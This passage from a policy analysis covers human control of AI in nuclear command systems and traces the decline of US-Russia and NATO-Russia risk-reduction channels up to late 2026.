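Whether the three-power formula is satisfied depends on what the officers did. If they compared the program's report with the original sensor data and had the authority to reject it, they clearly controlled the assessment. If they only confirmed that the program had produced a report, they were involved, but it is hard to say that they controlled anything. The formula commits the three powers to both "control and involvement" without explaining how they differ.

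Presidents have always relied on summaries prepared by computers and staff, and requiring a president to study raw radar data would be absurd. But someone in the older chain could usually explain why an alarm had gone off. If nobody can do this for an AI system, a president who questions an alarm will have only the program's own confidence score as an answer.

This case is still mostly hypothetical. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, including the interpretation of large data streams. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) quotes this testimony and concludes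 that a human in the loop is necessary but far from sufficient.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the system, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. Soviet leaders considered but rejected a fully automatic version. In the version they built, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communication with the General Staff was lost, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile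 Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

Perimeter keeps people in the loop, since nothing happens unless the officers in the bunker act. But the system gives them the power to act only when it assesses that a nuclear attack has taken place. Russia's 2026 report also states that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter fits that claim only if switching it on in advance counts as the decision.

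Yarynich defended the system by arguing that it gave leaders a reason to wait. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. This is a serious argument against treating human control as a simple measure of safety, because a system with somewhat less human control at the end of the process might give people more time at the beginning. But the same argument would apply to a version without the bunker crew, in which a false reading and a broken cable could start a war.

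North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. Outsiders do not know whether this means that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would do so under standing orders.

### A weapon with nobody aboard

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile once it has left the silo, so human control over it can only mean control over its launch. Horowitz dislikes the term "human in the loop" because no human is in the loop after launch.

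An uncrewed vehicle with a longer journey is harder to classify. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The trip would take many hours at least, and the war might end before the torpedo arrived. A bomber's crew could turn back if ordered, but a torpedo is hard to contact because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and an enemy could jam or imitate a signal to an uncrewed aircraft. Designers therefore have to choose what the vehicle does when it loses contact. If it carries on, human control ended at launch. A military that wants a reliable deterrent will be tempted to choose this option, because if the vehicle turns back, an enemy could defeat it by cutting the link.

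The American texts commit the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. For missiles, this presumably means ordering no further launches. For a vehicle still on its way to a target, it might reasonably mean being able to stop the vehicle, but none of the official texts covers that case.

### One missile, two kinds of warhead

China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If China adopted the American distinction, a nuclear-armed DF-26 would require human control, while a conventionally armed one would require only an appropriate level of human judgement. The software might be the same in both. A rival watching by satellite would see the same launch either way, so it could not tell which rule the crew had followed.

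Keeping humans in control is harder for the state under attack. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that the missiles had AI guidance, although their source is a Pakistani think tank. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. A human assessment in that time would be little more than a guess. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. Pakistan could keep its promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and still let AI assess whether an incoming missile is nuclear.

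### An illusion of safety?

Saltini and Pan (2024) make the most developed criticism of the pledge in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, arguing that a promise to keep humans in the loop offers "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also limit the probability of an accidental launch. Operators may trust a system too much, or distrust it so much that they ignore a correct warning, and having a person present doesn't solve either problem.

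Saltini and Pan borrow their alternative from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mainly prescribed particular safety features, but over time they added targets for results. By 1986 they had set a benchmark for reactors of less than one large radioactive release per million years of operation. The regulators explain the approach with the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet but can use either a ripcord or an automatic device. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as one accidental launch in 10 million years. States would first promise that AI will not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then test each design against that limit.

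The test would use event trees, which start from a fault and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. As an invented example, suppose that an AI program produces convincing but false evidence of an attack once a year. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000, officers checking the source data miss it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the false warning orders a launch 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives one accidental launch in 10 million years, which is at the limit. Now suppose that automation bias causes the officers to miss half of the errors that reach them. Although the same people are still involved, the result is one launch in 200,000 years, or fifty times the limit.

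An obvious objection is that nobody knows the actual numbers. Reactor engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record of AI giving leaders false warnings. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They still think trying would be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

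That is a good reason for a state to draw event trees for its own systems, but a weaker basis for an agreement between rivals, since neither would show the other its calculations. Saltini and Pan complain that nobody can easily verify a pledge of human control, but the same is true of a promised probability. The pledge at least rules out something definite, a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, and Scharre and Depp call China's acceptance of it in 2024 "a valuable first step". Kimball proposes the more concrete benchmark of keeping AI warning software physically disconnected from launch systems. A rival could not easily check this either, but engineers would know whether they had complied.

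### The sentence that Washington dropped

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the pledge for a different reason. They worry that promising to let only humans decide on nuclear use implies that such a decision is acceptable when a human makes it. According to Su and colleagues, these officials raised the concern in closed meetings when the United States was seeking support for its 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The original draft contained the three-power sentence almost word for word. The United States removed it, and the version that other governments later endorsed contains no commitment on nuclear weapons.

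A rule about who may decide to use nuclear weapons does not make the decision lawful or right, though states that want to abolish these weapons have good reason to be careful about texts that regulate their use. Other supporters of disarmament have concluded that the principle is worthwhile. In 2025, Mexico sponsored a General Assembly resolution that urged nuclear-weapon states to keep command systems containing AI under human control. *Messages from Moscow* recounts that the resolution passed but Russia and other nuclear-weapon states opposed it, even though several of them had already made much the same promise in their own words.

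## United States and Russia: how the strategic stability talks ended

Russia and the United States have both promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but neither can easily ask what the other means by this promise, because they have not held their strategic dialogue since January 2022. The dialogue was the newest of several channels the two governments had set up since 1963. Most of the surviving channels pass short messages between offices, so neither side has to agree to a meeting.

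### Messages, notices and commissions

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which carried typed text rather than voice. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft had been sent, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

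A September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could lead to nuclear war. The agreement has no end date and does not exclude software faults. But it works better when operators are unsure what they have detected than when software misidentifies an object with high confidence. If a program wrongly labels reflected sunlight as a missile, its operators may see no reason to send a notice, because the object appears to have been identified.

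Arms treaties also created standing commissions, which gave weapons specialists from both countries a reason to keep meeting. The first followed the SALT agreements of 1972, which set the first limits on US and Soviet long-range missiles. The New START commission, called the Bilateral Consultative Commission, normally met twice a year.

In September 1987 the governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the defence ministry in Moscow, where duty staff exchange notices in fixed formats around the clock. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. (Other agreements cover close encounters between the two countries' ships, aircraft and troops.)

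In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the centres for notices about cyber incidents, which their founders had not planned for. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia about its interference in the American election. Adding cyber incidents was fairly easy because the offices, staff and links already existed, and adding notices about AI malfunctions would be fairly easy for the same reason.

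The US and Russian militaries came closest to sharing their warnings of attack at the end of 1999, when many people feared that the date change would disrupt computers. Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado and watched data from the US warning system, so that a blank or garbled screen in Russia would not cause panic. In June 2000 Putin and Bill Clinton agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

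### Talks that stopped and restarted

None of these arrangements required officials to explain their nuclear doctrine or their worries about the other side's. Officials did that in looser formats, which were much easier to stop. In 2009 Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, set up a commission with working groups on many subjects, including one on arms control and international security. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended the commission's work and most military contacts, but both sides kept carrying out New START throughout the dispute, including inspections of missile bases.

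Talks on strategic stability resumed in Helsinki in September 2017 and continued irregularly until 2020. By then the first Trump administration wanted China to take part. In June 2020 the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, had Chinese flags placed in front of empty seats at the talks in Vienna and published a photograph of them. A Chinese official complained that nobody had asked for China's consent. In February 2021, days before New START was due to expire, Biden and Putin extended it for five years, the most the treaty allowed.

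### The dialogue of 2021

Biden and Putin announced the Strategic Stability Dialogue in Geneva on 16 June 2021. In their joint statement, they said the dialogue would "lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures". Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who had led the Russian side since 2017, and their delegations met in Geneva on 28 July and 30 September.

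At the second meeting, the two governments set up two working groups. The Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control was to consider what should follow New START. The Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects had a broader and vaguer subject. Neither government published detailed terms of reference, but their public positions suggest what each hoped to raise. Russia wanted its usual broad agenda, including missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. The United States wanted to cover all nuclear warheads, including the short-range ones that no treaty had limited, and new Russian systems such as the Poseidon torpedo.

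AI would have fitted best in the second group, which covered capabilities and actions with strategic effects. Software that helps to find mobile missiles is such a capability, even if it is not part of a nuclear weapon system, and tampering with the data used to train a warning system would be such an action. The first group could have drafted a joint principle on human control. This is conjecture, since nothing public shows that either side had proposed AI as a topic, and neither government announced results from the groups.

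The third and last session took place on 10 January 2022, when about 100,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine. The State Department called it an extraordinary session. In December, Russia had published two draft treaties that would have stopped NATO from expanding, and Ryabkov came to Geneva to press those demands. Sherman rejected any limit on NATO membership but offered to discuss missile deployments and military exercises in Europe. Biden and Putin had created the talks to discuss nuclear risk, but the delegates spent the last session on a dispute about Europe's political order that they had no power to settle.

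### From the invasion to the end of New START

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within days the United States halted the dialogue. American officials said they still wanted to preserve New START. The treaty's inspections had been on hold since March 2020 because of the pandemic, and negotiators were trying to restart them. On 8 August 2022 Russia temporarily barred inspections of its sites, arguing that Western sanctions and visa rules prevented its inspectors from travelling to the United States on equal terms.

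The Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to take up the problem in Cairo from 29 November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. Ryabkov said that Washington wanted to talk only about inspections and was ignoring Russian priorities, and he also cited American conduct in Ukraine. The commission's last meeting was in October 2021.

On 21 February 2023 Putin told the Russian parliament that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Chatham House, a London research institute, attributes this to Russia's unwillingness to admit American inspectors. Putin gave broader reasons, saying it was absurd to let Americans inspect bomber bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them, and that any future talks would have to take British and French weapons into account. The Russian foreign ministry said the same day that Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits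 and continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

The rest of the exchange broke down over the next few months. Russia did not supply the figures due in March, so the United States withheld its own detailed figures. In May it published its overall totals and invited Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. On 1 June the State Department announced that it would also stop reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers.

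The next day Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States was ready to discuss nuclear risks and a successor to New START without preconditions and without first resolving the two countries' other differences. Washington later sent a written proposal, which Moscow rejected in December 2023. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said in January 2024 that Russia did not rule out such talks in the future, but that the West would first have to abandon its hostile policy. The United States had stopped the talks in early 2022 because of Ukraine, and Russia was now refusing to resume them for the same reason.

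On 22 September 2025 Putin made a smaller offer. Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and took no steps that would upset the balance. Donald Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal reply. Chatham House suspects that Putin's main motive was to avoid the cost of an arms race during the war. It also notes that the offer did not provide for inspections or data exchanges and did not cover Russia's new systems. These are good reasons not to treat the offer as a substitute for the treaty. But accepting it would have had little downside for Washington in the first year and would have given the two sides a reason to meet.

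In January 2026 Trump told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." New START ended on 5 February, and the same day he called for experts to negotiate an improved, modernised treaty. According to Chatham House, the expiry left the two countries without agreed limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in more than 50 years. A week later Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, though neither side can now send inspectors to verify this.

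### What the two sides lost and what still works

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. For judging what the other side was doing, the checks were at least as useful as the limits. Inspectors could visit bases up to 18 times a year, and on some visits they chose a missile and counted its warheads, which no satellite can do. Twice a year, each side gave the other data on its missiles, launchers and bombers, base by base. Between these exchanges, the two sides notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving the factory. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor it.

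Satellites still photograph the bases, but analysts no longer have an official record to compare with the pictures. If a missile launcher is missing from its usual place, Russia will not notify them whether it has gone for repair or conversion. Software trained to detect unusual activity will also have to learn what is normal from observation alone, which is harder while the war disrupts routine activity.

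The officials who understood the old system are also leaving. Chatham House reports that layoffs and restructuring at the State Department have weakened its capacity to negotiate, while Russian sanctions on foreign research institutes have made it harder for outside experts to preserve that knowledge.

The systems for sending notices are most of what remains, and they have worked during the war. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but belongs to a class that the 1988 agreement does not cover. The Kremlin said its risk reduction centre had nevertheless sent Washington an automatic notice about 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief warning through this channel. American officers could then check the message against what their satellites detected.

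| Channel | What it carries or carried | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1963 | Urgent messages between leaders | Exists, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that it was not in use |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of unexplained nuclear incidents and trouble with warning systems | In force |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Notices in fixed formats | Carried the Oreshnik notice in November 2024 |
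| Launch notifications, 1988 | 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Both sides said in 2023 that they would continue |
| Exercise notifications, 1989 | 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year | The United States said in 2023 that it would continue |
| New START verification, 2011 | Inspections, data and notices of changes | Visits stopped in 2020 and data exchange in 2023; the treaty ended in February 2026 |
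| Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2011 | Questions about carrying out New START | Last met in October 2021 |
| Strategic Stability Dialogue, 2021 | Doctrine, future arms control and strategic capabilities | Last met in January 2022 |

One broken link came back on the day New START expired. US European Command announced on 5 February 2026 that the two countries had agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level dialogue between their militaries. The agreement followed meetings there between General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe, and senior Russian and Ukrainian officers. The announcement described a steady channel for use while the parties worked towards peace in Ukraine, and said that such contact had stopped in the autumn of 2021. (Defence ministers and chiefs of staff did speak by telephone several times after that.)

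The channel could matter a great deal if a Russian missile strayed or two aircraft collided. But it does not replace strategic dialogue, because the announcement set no nuclear agenda and European Command does not run American early warning or the long-range nuclear forces. An officer would need another channel to ask how Russian software handles an ambiguous launch.

### The terms for talking in 2026

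After the treaty expired, each government said it wanted talks but set a condition it could not meet alone. Washington wanted China to take part. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in July 2026 that control of strategic weapons had to involve all three countries. In August the Russian daily Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way and that Washington wanted a better agreement than the one Putin had proposed, and one that included China. Its source added that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

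On 23 June Ryabkov told a conference in Moscow that he had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. He said that Washington would first have to change its policy towards Russia noticeably, and that it had not done so. He also insisted that Britain and France take part in any such discussions, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In August he said that Russia was open to dialogue, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. By 16 September he was saying that the prospects for dialogue depended on whether Washington recognised that it had to improve relations in earnest, according to the news site Lenta.ru.

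The American demand to include China makes some sense for talks on limiting weapons, since American planners now face two large nuclear rivals. The Russian demand to include Britain and France makes sense for similar reasons. Neither demand makes much sense for talks about false alarms. In Colorado in 1999, American officers explained to Russian officers how they check a warning, and they didn't need Chinese, British or French delegates there to do it.

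Trump raised three-way talks again when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, responded on 28 September that US-Russian arms control talks were long overdue and should have restarted "yesterday". He also said that the subject required long and painstaking work by experts, and that China had repeatedly made clear that it would not take part, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Beijing argues that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two.

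On 20 October the Kremlin and the foreign ministry seemed to contradict each other within a few hours. Around midday Peskov said Russia was convinced that the dialogue needed to resume urgently, RIA Novosti reported. That afternoon Ryabkov said that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on arms control apart from occasional meetings of senior officials at events such as the UN General Assembly. He added that Russia did not see the *predposylki* for resuming one, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti. He meant that the circumstances that would justify talks did not exist. A dictionary may translate the word as "preconditions", which could make the remark sound like Sullivan's offer to talk without preconditions, although Ryabkov meant almost the opposite.

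A reporter had asked Peskov whether strategic stability belonged on the agenda of a possible meeting between the two countries, while Ryabkov was describing the state of the dialogue and its prospects. Together, their answers form a bargaining position in which Russia presents the talks as urgent but makes them conditional on better relations. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which gave a fuller account of Ryabkov's terms, he wanted a clear improvement in American policy towards Russia, which the Russian leadership would judge for itself.

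The Kremlin was choosing to hold back the nuclear talks, and poor relations alone do not explain the refusal. In the same remarks, Ryabkov welcomed American mediation over Ukraine and spoke well of the prospects for energy cooperation, and according to CCTV he said the two intelligence services remained in contact. The two governments could evidently meet when they wanted to.

Ryabkov also objected to what he saw as the American habit of picking whichever strategic stability topic Washington currently needed. He gave the example of nuclear testing, complaining that the Americans were trying to introduce practices that contradicted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States has never ratified. (Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023.) His objection is a bad sign for starting with narrow talks on AI, because an American proposal for them would look like another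 case of picking. A multilateral setting might be easier. Ryabkov told the radio station Govorit Moskva and other reporters that new contacts were possible while France coordinated the group of five recognised nuclear powers, though only on the margins of international meetings.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Eight days earlier, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that AI was on the agenda. The Post's unnamed sources said negotiators had set aside Ukraine and Korea as too difficult and were discussing a shared commitment to restrict AI in nuclear command. If the report was right, Russian officials were willing to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Americans less than a month after Ryabkov said he saw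 no grounds for a dialogue.

The leaders' declaration does not mention AI. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. The declaration also commits the three countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The public record does not show whether negotiators failed to agree on AI or the leaders left it for the promised dialogue.

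Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no time frame and made no arms control commitments. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the declaration's sentence about nuclear war but told them that rhetoric was not enough. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that China had done well to avoid committing to three-way nuclear negotiations that it considers unfair.

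The next day, Ryabkov told reporters in St Petersburg that the summit might become a starting point, RIA Novosti reported. But he saw no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. Kommersant also reported his familiar argument that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing.

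His answer did not necessarily rule out the dialogue on reducing risks that the leaders had promised in Shenzhen, because the reporters had asked about arms control. His point about new kinds of arms could even be a reason to include AI in that dialogue. But he also said it was too early to discuss the format of any negotiations.

On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser, said the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the leaders had discussed. According to the news site Life.ru, he knew of no scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks but said the ministries could arrange them without further instructions.

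## Russia and NATO: the NATO-Russia Council and military contacts

The military channel that Washington and Moscow restored in Abu Dhabi is bilateral and not part of NATO, although General Grynkewich commands both American forces in Europe and the alliance's. NATO held its own talks with Russia from 1997 to 2022. The most useful of these covered nuclear doctrine and nuclear accidents, subjects that few other talks among so many governments have addressed.

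### Why an alliance needs separate talks

Three NATO members have nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, the United States 3,700, France 290 and Britain 225, according to Al-Monitor's *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances, urges cooperation* (2026). The United States has also kept nuclear weapons in Europe since late 1954, when it sent nuclear artillery to Germany, according to *NATO as a nuclear alliance* (2017). Outside experts think about 100 bombs remain, some of which the host countries' own aircraft would drop in a war. Russian officers would therefore need to talk to several governments to learn how NATO might use nuclear weapons.

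The two sides' forces are also very close together. In August 2024, NATO's *Relations with Russia* reported that more than 40,000 troops were under direct NATO command in the east of the alliance, with battlegroups in eight countries from Estonia to Bulgaria. Russia has announced that it is stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus. Russia's exclave of Kaliningrad lies between Poland and Lithuania. In September 2026, Moscow warned that it could use nuclear weapons if NATO tried to cut the territory off, according to The Straits Times' *NATO general sets out tough military response to any 'foolish' Russian attack* (2026). A ballistic missile can fly 500 kilometres, roughly the distance from Kaliningrad to Berlin, in about five minutes.

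### The Founding Act and the first council

NATO and Russia declared in their *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997) that they "do not consider each other as adversaries". The Act, a political commitment rather than a treaty, listed nuclear doctrine and strategy among the subjects on which they would exchange views. NATO also repeated an earlier assurance that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons in new member states, and said it did not expect to station substantial combat forces there permanently as long as Europe stayed as secure as it then was. The presidents of Poland and the three Baltic states, none of which had yet joined NATO, welcomed the Act the day it was signed.

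The Act set up a Permanent Joint Council, which Lunn calls "a cumbersome mechanism" in *The NATO-Russia Council* (2013). Its three chairs were NATO's secretary general, the Russian ambassador and an allied ambassador chosen by rotation. The allies dealt with Russia as a bloc, an arrangement known as "NATO+1", and Russian diplomats complained that they were being told of decisions instead of taking part in them. Russia walked out in 1999 when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and returned after the bombing ended.

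After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the two sides wanted to cooperate against terrorism, and NATO was about to admit more eastern members. In May 2002 they replaced the joint council with the NATO-Russia Council, where each ally sat as a separate country and Russia sat as an equal. It worked by consensus, so Russia could block a joint decision but not one NATO made alone.

### Seminars, exercises and glossaries

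The Council did some work on nuclear weapons, but its scope was narrow. Experts held several seminars on nuclear doctrine and strategy, lessons from nuclear weapons accidents, and how to respond to an improvised nuclear device. Between 2004 and 2007, representatives of the Council's members also watched four field exercises, in Russia, France, Britain and the United States, in which each country practised responding to a nuclear weapons accident. Observers at these exercises could see how a rival would secure a damaged warhead, but they would have learned nothing about how it checks a warning of attack.

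Cooperation on missile defence went further in practice, then stalled. A study begun in 2003 examined whether allied and Russian systems for protecting troops against shorter-range missiles could work together, and officers tested joint procedures in command-post and computer exercises. In 2010 NATO and Russian leaders approved a shared assessment of missile threats and ordered an analysis of how they might cooperate in future. But Russia feared that NATO's planned defences in Europe would weaken its deterrent. NATO denied this, and the two sides never built a joint system.

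A project outside the nuclear field may offer more lessons for AI. Under the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, NATO and Russia exchanged air traffic data and warned each other early about suspicious aircraft, hoping to prevent another attack like that of September 11, 2001. Both sides shared what their systems had detected without handing over the systems themselves.

The Council and its predecessor also produced glossaries. The *NATO-Russia Glossary of Contemporary Political and Military Terms* of 2001 defined terms in English, French and Russian for diplomats, officers and researchers. According to NATO's *User's Guide*, the compilers followed each side's own usage where they could. By May 2011, a consolidated glossary held more than 7,000 agreed terms in Russian and English, and the alliance's senior military officer and the chief of the Russian general staff had become its joint editors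 (NATO, 2011). The Council's nuclear experts compiled a separate glossary of nuclear terms.

This is a useful model for AI because translation is a problem here. Russian texts usually render "human control" with the word *kontrol*, which often means checking or inspection, whereas the Russian for command is *upravlenie*. An English speaker may therefore read a Russian promise of human control as stronger than a Russian official intended. A glossary would also get round Russia's objection to writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because a glossary need not create any obligations. The five recognised nuclear powers (P5, 2022) stated in their own nuclear glossary that it had no legal status and changed no treaty. The lack of obligations is also a weakness, since two governments can agree on what "human control" means and still not practise it.

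### From Crimea to January 2022

NATO suspended formal Council meetings after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 and resumed them the following spring. It went much further after Russia annexed Crimea. In April 2014 the allies suspended all practical cooperation, which ended the seminars and exercises, but kept the Council available for talks between ambassadors.

The ambassadors met in June 2014 and did not meet again until 2016. The Council met three times a year in 2016 and 2017 and twice a year in 2018 and 2019, with Ukraine always first on the agenda. Ozawa (2021) described the result as de facto deadlock in *Adapting NATO-Russia dialogue*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, and saw reason to reconsider whether such limited dialogue was worthwhile. Contacts between senior officers were somewhat more successful. In April 2018, for instance, NATO's top commander, Curtis Scaparrotti,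 met the chief of the Russian general staff, Valery Gerasimov, in Baku.

In October 2021 NATO expelled eight members of the Russian mission in Brussels as undeclared intelligence officers. Russia suspended the whole mission and closed NATO's information office in Moscow. It also halted the work of NATO's military liaison mission there, which had linked NATO's Military Committee with the Russian defence ministry since 2002. Russia told the allies to contact its ambassador to Belgium if they needed anything.

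The Council's last meeting was in Brussels on 12 January 2022, two days after the final session of the US-Russian dialogue and six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The draft agreement that Russia had sent in December would have ended NATO's expansion and barred the alliance from keeping forces in eastern Europe beyond those there in May 1997. It also proposed measures that NATO might have accepted in another setting, such as emergency telephone lines and better ways to prevent incidents over the Baltic and Black Seas. The allies asked about the Russian troops around Ukraine and refused to compromise on membership. According to NATO (2022), its secretary general invited Russia to a series of further meetings on both sides' security concerns.

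### What is left

On 3 December 2025, Polish foreign minister Radosław Sikorski told reporters after a NATO meeting that Secretary General Mark Rutte had announced that the NATO-Russia Council "no longer exists". He added that neither the Council nor the Founding Act was still in effect, according to TASS's *NATO has decided to disband NATO-Russia Council, says Sikorski*. NATO does not appear to have published such a decision. Its summary of the meeting does not mention the Council, and neither does the Polish government's *Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski takes part in NATO foreign ministers meeting* (2025). Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said it was senseless to comment because, in her view, NATO had already destroyed even basic contacts.

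RUSI's *NATO and the Schrödinger's Cat* recounts how officials and analysts have pronounced the Founding Act dead several times since 2014, only for other allies to revive it. The Act's status matters for nuclear weapons because it contains NATO's assurance that it has "no intention, no plan and no reason" to deploy them on the territory of new members. In March 2025 Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, publicly urged Washington to station nuclear weapons in his country. If the Act is void, Russia can no longer be sure what NATO's policy on such deployments is, and it has no council in which to ask.

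Some military channels survive. Patterson (2025), in *NATO's Future Russia Strategy*, a report for the alliance's parliamentary assembly, found that the two sides kept only "the most essential levels of military-to-military communications". A year later Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, confirmed that an emergency channel existed. "When needed, we use it," he said, according to Vesti. Three days later he told RIA Novosti that the state of relations, for which he said Russia was not to blame, made the need for the channel obvious. Grynkewich told the Italian newspaper *La Stampa* in November 2026 that such channels should stay open to prevent misunderstandings, Vesti reported. The two sides rarely agree so closely, but neither has publicly explained what the channel may be used for or whether it covers nuclear incidents.

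Contacts with individual allies have also shrunk. In December 2025 Russia cancelled military cooperation agreements with France, Portugal and Canada. Two weeks later its government approved ending ten more, along with a memorandum with Britain, as Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia terminates military treaties with 11 European countries* (2025) reported.

### AI and conventional weapons near Russian nuclear bases

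In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, NATO allies announced investments in "deep precision strike", meaning accurate conventional weapons that can hit targets far behind the front. They also said they were building a shared "warfighting cloud", a network for pooling military data, and "adopting powerful AI models". None of these capabilities is nuclear, but a military that can find important targets quickly and hit them accurately could damage nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

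Some of Russia's missile submarines are based at Gadzhiyevo on the Kola Peninsula, roughly 100 kilometres from Norway. No public evidence shows that NATO uses AI to watch the base. But analysts have studied satellite images of it for decades, and sorting images is one of the things AI does best, so Russian planners would be foolish to assume that NATO doesn't. They also know that Ukrainian drones have destroyed nuclear-capable bombers, some of them on the same peninsula.

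Grynkewich told a conference in Warsaw in October 2026 that if an attacker pressed on, NATO would strike "anything and everything that supports, sustains, and controls that force", The Straits Times reported. This is a reasonable warning to an invader, but Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Some Russian missile units and command posts may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A program that ranks targets by how many units communicate with them could rank such a post near the top. To remove it, NATO's planners would have to know that it also served nuclear forces, which Russia has reasons to keep secret.

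Identification can also fail in simpler ways. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought Ukrainian air defences had probably fired it at an incoming Russian missile. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300, so software could have identified the missile type correctly and still attributed it to the wrong country. Russia denied responsibility at once, but its unsupported denial carried little weight with the Polish government.

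### The Russian case and the eastern members' case

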